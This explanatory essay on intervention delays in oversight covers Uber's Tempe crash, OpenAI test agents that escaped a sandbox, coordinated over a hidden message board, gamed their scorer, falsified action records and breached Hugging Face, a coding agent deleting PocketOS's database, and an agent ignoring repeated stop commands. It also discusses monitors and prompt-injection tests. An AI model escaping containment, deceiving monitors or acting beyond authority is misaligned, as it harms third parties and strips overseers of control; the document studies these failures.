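In Tempe, the software detected the pedestrian 5.4 seconds before it alerted the operator, and the alarm came only 0.2 seconds before impact. Nearly all of the delay therefore falls outside intervention delay. This was a silent failure, although the sensors worked throughout.

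### The cost of braking for nothing

Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quotes Uber's explanation that it disabled emergency braking under computer control to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior". It also relays a claim by two anonymous sources at Uber that the company had made the system less sensitive to unidentified objects. The article cites Timothy Lee of Ars Technica, who explains that more cautious software is safer but brakes needlessly more often, making the ride less comfortable. Lee reports that Uber was hurrying to offer rides to paying passengers by the end of the year.

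A needless stop can cause a crash as well as discomfort. If a car at 40 mph brakes at 9 m/s² with another car one second behind, and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, he hits the first car at about 28 mph. With a gap of two seconds, he stops in time. The danger of a needless stop therefore depends heavily on whether anyone is close behind, which the Uber car's rear-facing radars and cameras could have detected. A system could brake at once when the road behind is empty and require more evidence when another car is close.

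If a needless emergency stop on an empty road has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously hurting someone, and failing to brake in a real emergency has a 1 in 2 chance, braking is safer whenever the probability of a real emergency is above 0.2%. If traffic is heavy and the first risk rises to 1 in 50, the threshold rises to about 4%. These risks are invented, but under them, Uber's software would have had to raise about 500 false emergencies for every real one to justify the wait on an empty road on safety grounds. If the software was that unreliable, it would have been better to drive the car more slowly or keep it off public roads until the software improved, since ignoring the warnings removes the protection they were supposed to provide.

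After the crash, Uber changed the software to apply up to maximum braking when it could not avoid a collision, so that the impact would be less severe. The company also made Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available during tests, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. The NTSB approved of these changes, most of which add a separate layer of protection that does not depend on the software classifying objects correctly.

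### Allowing for slow responses

Systems that hand control to a person need to allow for variation in response times as well as the average. Suppose half of drivers take over in two seconds and half take six. A warning five seconds before a collision would come too late for half of them, even though the average response time is four seconds. Average times for a complete response varied at least as much across the studies that Stanton and Baber collected, from about 17 to 90 seconds. Three of the six studies behind that range were about aviation and three about process control, so the figures do not apply directly to a driver who only has to press a pedal. They are more relevant to someone who has to find out what is happening before choosing what to do.

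A person who supervises driverless cars remotely is closer to the second case. She may be watching several vehicles, and when one needs help she has to work out which one and why before she can act. In Bogg and Birrell's experiment with amber borders, the vehicles had already stopped, so waiting an extra ten seconds delayed passengers without putting anyone in greater danger. A car heading towards a pedestrian at 40 mph travels nearly 600 feet in that time. The supervisor can reasonably wait to see whether a stationary vehicle will move off by itself, but a moving car has to be able to brake for a pedestrian without her.

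## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had more than six weeks to intervene, compared with the 21 seconds the signaller at Ladbroke Grove had between his first alarm and the collision. In late May they saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and they investigated two alerts before the intrusion began on 11 July.

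An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI was testing agents with ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well a model finds and exploits security flaws in software. The company ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on the sandbox to contain the models.

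### The signals and what OpenAI did about them

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), many of the sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software from a package service that OpenAI hosted. In May, agents in training runs began using this service as a message board to communicate with each other, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. On 26 May (UTC), they also used it to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw instances of disallowed internet access and an agent using the message board. The report describes no attempt to stop the runs.

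On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to the evaluation and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

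The agents used the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

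The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs that afternoon. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, and this overlap connected the two incidents.

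| Signal | Response | Time until the intrusion began | Time until OpenAI began stopping the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team sees disallowed internet access | None described | 46 days | 54 days |
| 27 June: alert about a network scan | Staff let the evaluation continue | 14 days | 22 days |
| 5 July: alert after the package service fails | Repair, then a restart on 7 July | 6 days | 14 days |
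| 16 July: Hugging Face announces the attack | OpenAI asks about its own data | Already over | 3 days |
| 19 July, 12:03: alert about unusual account activity | Responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 | Already over | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The intervention delay was 54 days from the first signal, and all of the July damage to Hugging Face happened during that time. The repair on 5 July was also an intervention, but it kept agents off the internet for only a little over two days.

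According to Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before major hack*, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. He argues that catching this could have prevented the July intrusion. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Unless someone at OpenAI noticed the probing at the time, the 13 days from then to 26 May count as sensor delay. Until then, OpenAI had monitored agents' reasoning mainly when its staff used coding agents, rather than during training and evaluation runs.

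### Why the signals did not lead to a stop

OpenAI states that its responders traced the June alert to an evaluation and that on-call staff advised against stopping it. It does not say why. The most likely reason, though this is an inference, is that the evaluation seemed to explain the alert. Agents in ExploitGym are told to attack software, so their normal activity can look like an attack. If so, staff interpreted a warning as normal activity, much as Enbridge's analysts attributed leak alarms to column separation.

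The explanation was true, but it did not establish that the test was still within its limits, and the responders had also found a message board and a route into the wider network. Suppose that one in every 100 alerts traced to an evaluation comes from agents that have escaped their sandbox. A network scan is about equally likely whether or not the agents have escaped, so a scan alone leaves the probability near 1%. Now suppose that half of the escaped groups, but only 1% of the contained ones, build a message board and use a shared service to reach other systems. With those findings, the probability that the alert came from escaped agents rises to 34%. These figures are invented, but they show that the responders' findings were more useful evidence than the alert itself.

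The May observation may have had a similar explanation. OpenAI says that reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended, is common, and that it has patched the vast majority of cases it has seen. Staff who see many small cheats could easily mistake unauthorised internet access for another. This is also an inference, since OpenAI does not say what the team thought or whom it told.

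OpenAI says more explicitly that knowledge did not reach people with authority. It states that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response on 5 July. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's companion post, contrasts this with what the internal team had seen in late May. The responders of 27 June had also identified the message board, only eight days before the leaders needed to know about it, so at least two groups had the information. At FirstEnergy, too, different people took calls about the same failing grid and recorded them in separate logs.

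Unclear authority probably contributed, although OpenAI does not say so directly. This inference is based on its planned remedies, which include specifying which teams must join the response to an incident and who may pause an activity or approve restarting it. OpenAI does say that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents. An alignment researcher might have seen the messages as a training problem, while a security engineer might have seen a scan from a known source.

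The July repair dealt with part of the problem. OpenAI states that it removed the shared credential and blocked the vulnerable routes, and it writes in a companion post that the broader implications were "not yet understood" when evaluations resumed. The evidence strongly suggests that staff were treating the incident as a flaw in the package service. The more lasting cause was the agents' tendency to look for a way around their restrictions when they were stuck. The model that drove the intrusion had trained during the weeks when agents had a message board and internet access. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded the model for similar behaviour, and rebuilding the service could not undo the effects of that training.

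Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, so the repair had blocked at least some routes. Anyone who saw these failures could have taken them as false reassurance that the repair had worked, or as a sign that agents were still looking for a way out. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone saw them.

A cautious restart with a few agents might not have revealed the weakness either. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a new route. The chance that at least one succeeds is 98% with 20,000 agents, but 4% in a trial with 200. One success was enough, because agents could share what they had found. OpenAI needed either a test that deliberately searched for new routes or a limit that would hold even if an agent found one.

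OpenAI could also have restarted without the tasks that gave the agents the most reason to cheat. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them would have stopped part of the evaluation but lost little information, because a task that no model can solve does little to distinguish between models. However, OpenAI published the 93% figure after the intrusion, and the connection between hard tasks and escapes would have been less obvious in early July.

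Press accounts have treated the missed signals as chances to prevent the intrusion. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, stress that the company knew of the internet access in late May, and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that it failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An earlier response would not necessarily have prevented the intrusion, since the response of 5 July came before the intrusion and did not prevent it.

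### What the agents gained while OpenAI waited

The best figures on the agents' activity come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigation found that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluations. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 of them used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. The board had over 50 users within a few hours of its first message. About 700 agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

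Most of the agents' effort went into deceiving the program that scored them. In less than four hours, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), they found a general way to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they had read that ExploitGym would reject answers obtained this way, so they looked for clues about the scorer, including on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the information they broke into Hugging Face's systems to find could not have improved their scores.

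| Time (UTC) | What the agents gained |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Renewed internet access |
| 8 July, 16:01 | A new message board |
| 10 July, 09:41 | 14 Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed online |
| 11 July, 04:38 | The first confidential data from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The ability to run commands on a Hugging Face server |
| Early on 12 July | Administrator-level access to several groups of servers |
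| 13 July, 00:50 | Copies of private source code |

The agents took more than three days to get from the internet to Hugging Face's data, but less than 13 hours to get from their first command on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Delay therefore did more harm as the intrusion went on. If an alert had sounded at 04:38 on 11 July and staff had responded as quickly as they did on 19 July, they would have begun stopping the runs at 10:12, almost six hours before the first command. If the alert had sounded only at that first command, they would have begun at 21:41. By then the agents had a private key to Hugging Face's code repositories and a key to its internal network.

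The intrusion ended without anyone at OpenAI stopping it. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs finished at about the same time, around the start of 12 July, but could not establish why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. OpenAI reports that by then the agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model regained administrator control using material that the earlier agents had left on the package service. Five and a half hours passed between that day's alert and the first stopped runs. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. OpenAI does not say whether the responders spent this time investigating the alert, seeking permission or finding out how to stop the runs. It says that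 none of these events affected customer data.

The independent investigation can confirm much of what the agents did, but not what OpenAI's staff knew or decided. OpenAI set the study period as 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators examined almost nothing from before 7 July. The May activity, the company's safeguards and its response to the incident were outside the agreed scope. The main source for the delays in the first table is therefore OpenAI's account of its own conduct.

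Wijk and colleagues had only six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts to review, most of them extremely long. They delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and report that these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. Their counts of messages and participants are probably sound, because they had a little over 90% of the activity on the agents' message board. Their descriptions of what individual agents were trying to do are less certain.

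### The thirty-minute rule

OpenAI has extended a monitoring system that examines agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around security. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Its main remedy for slow decisions is a stop rule. If the paged teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

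This reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, the evaluation continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, an evaluation may continue only if the staff can show that the flag is wrong. If "conclusively" means 99% sure, for example, they must pause whenever the probability of real trouble is above 1%, and the 34% in the invented example is far above that.

The rule resembles Enbridge's ten-minute limit but is stricter about explanations. Enbridge staff could keep the oil flowing on any explanation they accepted, whereas OpenAI's teams have to prove that a flag is a false positive. How much stricter this is depends on what counts as a false positive, which OpenAI's report does not define. The June scan did happen, and it came from ExploitGym. Staff would have had to pause if a flag is false only when the activity did not occur or stayed within the evaluation's written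 limits, but they could have continued as before if "it's only the evaluation" is enough to make a flag false. Defining "false positive" would improve the rule more than shortening the time limit would.

The thirty-minute rule would have helped most on 19 July. A pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. In May, people noticed the problem themselves, so there was no page from which to count the 30 minutes. OpenAI says its new escalation procedure will also cover problems that employees notice. On 5 July, staff did take the service offline, but they mistakenly restarted the evaluations after only a partial diagnosis. The rule does not specify what staff must establish before a restart, though OpenAI plans to clarify who can approve one.

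An agent can do a lot in 30 minutes. On 26 June, agents obtained administrator control of the package service at 20:15 and created two administrator accounts, at 20:28 and 20:37. Even if monitoring had paged staff immediately, a team that used its full 30 minutes would have paused the run at 20:45, after both accounts had been created. If the notification had also taken 30 minutes, the pause would have come at 21:15. A stricter rule would pause the run first and then give staff 30 minutes to justify resuming it. That would make sense for the most dangerous evaluations, where a short interruption does much less harm than an escape.

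A pause must also take effect. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 on 19 July, and OpenAI had fully blocked new ones by the following day. The company is developing tools to halt a whole class of evaluations at once, and others to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page. Without automatic shutdown, an evaluation would keep running after an unanswered page, and the burden of proof would again fall on whoever wanted to stop it, as it did in June.

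### The cost of frequent false flags

OpenAI has not published how many of its flags are false, so we can only estimate the evaluation time lost to the rule using assumed numbers. Suppose the monitor pages staff 100 times a week and one page is real. If staff can prove 80% of the false flags false within 30 minutes, the rest will cause about 20 needless pauses, in addition to the pause for the real one. If each pause lasts four hours, the needless ones will take up about 80 hours of evaluation time a week.

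Each pause may still be worthwhile. Of the 21 flags that staff could not dismiss, one is real, or just under 5%. If a needless pause costs $20,000 and a timely one avoids a loss of $10 million, the stopping threshold is 0.2%, so the pauses would pay for themselves even if only one in 500 of these flags were real. Pauses cost less if staff can stop a single group of agents and leave the others running.

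The greater danger is that frequent false flags wear down the people who answer them. If one person from each of the safety, security and research teams spends the full half hour on every page, 100 pages a week take 150 hours of staff time. In the simulated chemical plant, people with a third task began to ignore unreliable alarms they would otherwise have checked. At OpenAI, tired staff are more likely to declare a flag false just before the time runs out, which lets the evaluation continue without a record of a broken rule.

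OpenAI could watch for this by having someone outside the team review a sample of dismissed flags. It could also compare the share of flags that staff dismiss shortly before a release with the share they dismiss at other times. If the share is higher before releases and the flags are much the same, the deadline is probably influencing the decision.

### Whether the new monitoring would have caught the agents in time

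OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If the breach began with the first access to confidential data, at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have come by 04:38 on 10 July. That is five hours before the agents found the 14 credentials, which would have left ample time to pause the runs under the thirty-minute rule. But it is also more than two days after the agents regained internet access. OpenAI doesn't specify which activity would have triggered the page, so the monitor might have detected the agents almost immediately or missed their first two days of activity.

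The claim is plausible, because the agents' written reasoning was often explicit. Some wrote that they were attacking a third party and that this was probably outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found that agents who planned to falsify records of their actions made little effort to disguise their reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning would have had strong evidence, more like the hallucination detector's signal than the faint drift that takes hundreds of readings to detect.

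However, the claim is a judgement made after the event. For its retrospective reviews, OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. The company does not say how much the deployed system benefited from these changes. A monitor adjusted to recognise one escape will do well on that escape, but may do worse on agents that find a different way to communicate.

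Catching the agents is also little evidence that the monitor works unless its false-flag rate is known, since a monitor that flagged every run would have caught them too. If OpenAI launches 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of them, staff receive 100 false flags from that batch. They might have had to find the important page among these false ones, as nurses do with alarms.

The two investigations also differ on how reliable a monitor's records were. OpenAI says it saw attempts to manipulate the record of an agent's actions, but none affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of their transcripts, which recorded one action when the agent had carried out another. All the cases were small tests. OpenAI may be referring to separate logs, but the difference matters because its monitor examines actions as well as reasoning.

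A better test would use incidents that the monitor's developers had not seen, and report both the escapes it caught and the flags it raised on ordinary runs. OpenAI says it is adding automated checks that regularly test whether its controls work. A staged escape could also test the on-call staff, if they did not know about it in advance. Responders received the June alert, identified its source and the message board, and still let the evaluation continue, so paging staff earlier would have helped only if they had then decided differently.

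### The employees' warnings

Months before the models escaped, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was appropriately monitoring the newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures.

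Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the newspaper that the company was committed to safety, took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged that it needed to improve its security faster. The exchange itself is fairly well supported because the newspaper's reporters saw the messages, but the article does not name the two employees, who were not authorised to speak publicly.

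The emails were about weak monitoring in general, not about something an agent had done, so they do not move the start of the delay earlier. But they complicate OpenAI's explanation. Its technical report describes leaders who lacked information in July, whereas these executives received a warning and prioritized the release date. Better communication would help with a lack of information but not with those priorities. If executives expect a delayed release to cost $50 million and an escape to cost $10 million, their stopping threshold is 83%, and they will keep testing until they are at least that sure something is wrong.

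A fixed rule can spare paged staff that calculation during an emergency, but only if they can pause a run without asking the people responsible for the release. OpenAI says that paged responders can end an experiment, but that it still has to clarify who decides on pauses in incidents of this kind. Employees told The New York Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. An on-call engineer who expects either of them to question a pause may look for a reason to dismiss the flag as false.

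OpenAI did not say in its technical report whether any team had paused an activity under the rule before publication. Pusateri said in September that the company had slowed some AI development, but a general slowdown doesn't show that a paged team paused a run because it could not dismiss a flag. To judge the rule, outsiders would need to know how many pages staff received, how many they dismissed within 30 minutes, and how many of the remaining runs they paused.

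## Approval prompts for AI coding agents

The thirty minutes in OpenAI's rule begin only after an agent has done something suspicious. Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, can also show the user a command and wait for approval before running it. The agent does nothing while it waits, so a slow answer only delays the work. The danger is answering too quickly, since a user who has approved hundreds of harmless commands may approve a harmful one without reading it.

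Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. The user could approve, refuse, or tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind. She could also interrupt the agent while it was working or switch the prompts off. Switching them off removes the chance to intervene before the agent acts, so the user has to notice a mistake while the agent is making it or afterwards.

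### The expected cost of a prompt

Whether an agent should ask for approval depends on the cost of interrupting the programmer with every prompt and the cost of the rare harmful action that nobody stops. Suppose a programmer's time is worth $72 an hour, or 2 cents a second, and one command in 10,000 does $10,000 of damage, so the expected loss is $1 per command. Reading a prompt properly takes 15 seconds and catches 90% of harmful commands. Clicking "approve" out of habit takes 5 seconds and catches 14%. These numbers are invented, although the 14% is close to a rate that Anthropic has measured.

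| Policy, per 100 commands | Interruptions | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompts | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Prompts approved out of habit | $10 | $86 | $96 |
| Prompts read properly | $30 | $10 | $40 |

Prompts that nobody reads are hardly better than none. A prompt that the user reads is worthwhile if the damage it prevents, on average, exceeds the 30 cents of her time it takes. The threshold for stopping a system works the same way. For a command that could do $10,000 of damage, asking is worthwhile if more than about one in 30,000 such commands is harmful. For a command that could do only $100 of damage, the threshold is about one in 300. A tool that asks equally often before deleting a database and before renaming a file must therefore ask too seldom in the first case or too often in the second.

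Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, analysed when a program should act, ask or do nothing in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule the meetings mentioned in it. The program estimated how likely the user was to want its help, then compared the expected value of each option. Suppose an unwanted action loses 100 units, failing to take a wanted one loses 10, and asking loses 2. The program should then act if the probability that the user wants the action is above 98%, do nothing if it is below 20%, and ask in between.

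Horvitz's method needs an estimate of how much a question burdens the user, which is hard to measure. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke had people answer emails and interrupted some of them by telephone or instant message. The interrupted participants finished sooner, with no loss of quality, but reported more stress, frustration and effort. Measuring only completion time would have missed these effects. Approval prompts may affect stress differently because they concern work the user is already doing, while the study's interruptions were questions from other people.

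Research on programmers has mostly dealt with assistants that suggest code. For *Reading Between the Lines* (2024), Mozannar, Horvitz and colleagues asked 21 programmers to watch recordings of their own sessions and label what they had been doing at each moment. Checking the assistant's suggestions took more of their time than any other activity. They would still need time to review suggestions even if the suggestions never interrupted them.

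Short interruptions add up because people use these tools so much. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. If a prompt appeared every three minutes and took 15 seconds to read, a user would spend 100 minutes a week reading prompts.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The earlier engineering post gave 93%. Many users also avoid some or all prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had created a rule pre-approving some shell commands, and 62% had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

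The approval rate alone is almost useless for measuring users' attention. If one command in 10,000 is harmful, catching every harmful command instead of none lowers a user's approval rate by only 0.01 percentage points. Users probably have other reasons for most of their refusals (3% of prompts), such as a command that would work but isn't what they wanted.

Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, and takes this as a sign that they look at plans more closely. That may be true, but a plan also contains more to disagree with than a command to list the files in a folder, so users would probably reject plans more often even if they paid equal attention to both.

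Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

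The decline suggests approval fatigue, which resembles alarm fatigue in nurses. In the invented example, an unread prompt costs 10 cents of the user's time. Once the catch rate falls to 5%, the prompt prevents only 5 cents of damage, so the user would be better off without it. Each harmless prompt also makes her less likely to read the next one, an effect the table leaves out.

The experiment may exaggerate how careless people are. The testers weren't risking their own code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, as some drivers on the test track may have. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and many real mistakes are harder to spot. Anthropic also makes the product that the results favour, and an independent repetition on programmers' own projects would be more convincing. Even if the true catch rate were three times as high, users would still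 approve most of the dangerous commands.

### Experience and interruptions

Experienced users rely on prompts less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% of turns among newer users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.)

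Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. That would be sensible, since reviewing the whole task once may reveal more than checking 50 commands separately. But the figures have other possible explanations. People who go on to complete 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. An agent that no longer stops for approval also gives its user more opportunities to interrupt it.

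Danger seems to have rarely been the main reason users interrupted. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups. The 9% interruption rate shows that many users were following the work, but it doesn't measure how often they would have caught a harmful command.

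Even a user who reads every prompt may not know what she is agreeing to. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents, Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people can intervene usefully only if they know what a system can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, adds that a user can approve a long series of individually reasonable operations without ever approving the result. Suppose an agent asks to copy a table, rename the copy, redirect the program to it and delete the original. The deletion looks like tidying up, but it is harmless only if the copy is complete, and a prompt that shows one command at a time doesn't show whether it is.

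### Replacing the user with a classifier

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. A second AI model, called the classifier, now checks many of the actions that would previously have triggered a prompt. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project without a check, but the classifier examines riskier actions, such as shell commands and requests to outside services. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approval.

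The check has two stages, and Anthropic published error rates for both.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised in an attempt to help, such as deleting shared branches of code when asked to "clean up old branches". A two-stage check can block these actions. The first stage flags suspect actions, and the second re-examines them and clears most of the false alarms, along with some actions that are overeager. If 100 of every 100,000 checked actions are overeager, the first stage alone would catch about 93 of them and wrongly block about 8,500 harmless actions. Both stages together would catch 83 and wrongly block about 400.

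A false alarm usually does little harm here because it goes to the agent, which looks for another way to do the task. The user hears about it only if the agent cannot proceed or needs her approval, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

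The classifier blocked 89% of the commands shown to the 1,053 testers, a much higher share than the testers caught. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have caught about 16. Adding a typical user's review to the classifier would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The same caution applies to the finding that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code).

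Outside testers have also examined the risk from attackers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier, then tested the improved version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier one had caught. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, planted instructions succeeded in 19% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran with full access, and in 5.8% with OpenAI's automatic review. Three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 attempts, and none succeeded. However, the average success rate against Anthropic's models was only 0.09% even without auto mode, so the test shows more about the value of OpenAI's reviewer than of Anthropic's.

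In the invented example, a classifier that catches between 83% and 89% of harmful commands leaves expected damage of $11 to $17 per 100 commands, compared with a total of $40 for a careful user. The classifier costs less only because it doesn't interrupt her. If a harmful command does $1 million of damage instead of $10,000, the careful user's total is $1,030 and the classifier's is $1,100 to $1,700, because she catches more harmful commands and her reading time is now a small part of the total. Consistent with this, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

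### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's live production database. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had permission to work on live systems, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Jer Crane, the founder, said the whole sequence took nine seconds.

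Railway hosted the database, and Abdelwahab reports the company's description of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and decided that a deletion would help. On the user's machine, it found an access token (a stored key that lets software give commands) that gave it control of everything in the account. It then sent Railway one command, which Railway's system carried out immediately.

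A prompt before that command would have been the last chance to intervene, and the user might have found it difficult to judge. The command contained the word "volumeDelete" and a code identifying the storage volume, but did not show that the volume held live customer data. A careful user might have refused it on seeing "delete", but by Anthropic's figures, most users who had already answered 50 prompts would have approved it.

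Crane wrote that he had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but this made no difference to the deletion. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. The command also made the backups unavailable to the customer, so they seemed to be gone. Railway, which also keeps separate off-site disaster backups, eventually recovered all the data.

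Railway already had a remedy but had not applied it everywhere. A user who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but a deletion by software command was immediate and permanent. Another customer had lost a volume through a software command on 13 April, before the deletion at PocketOS. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour period applied only to the website. Railway's staff could have treated the loss as a warning about the design, but the employee treated it as the customer's misunderstanding of a feature. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48 hours to software commands, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), and began delaying the deletion of backups too.

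### The stop messages that failed at Meta

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, saw her AI agent making a mistake and told it to stop, but it carried on. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage email, on her own computer. She had asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

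This had worked on a test inbox that was too small to trigger compaction, in which the program condenses earlier parts of a conversation because the model can process only a limited amount of text. Her real inbox was much larger and did trigger compaction, and the condensed version left out her instruction.

A screenshot shows Yue asking the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands to delete her older email. She then ran to her computer and stopped it there. Çıtak (2026) reports in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* that it deleted more than 200 messages.

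| Step | PocketOS | Yue's inbox |
|---|---|---|
| First usable signal | Only after the deletion | By 6:00 p.m. |
| A person sees it | Within ten minutes of the deletion | By 6:00 p.m. |
| Decision to act | Within ten minutes of the deletion | 6:01 p.m. |
| Action takes effect | More than 30 hours later, when the data was restored | After 6:03 p.m., at the computer |
| Damage after the first signal | The outage, but none of the deletion | Deletions continued for at least three minutes |

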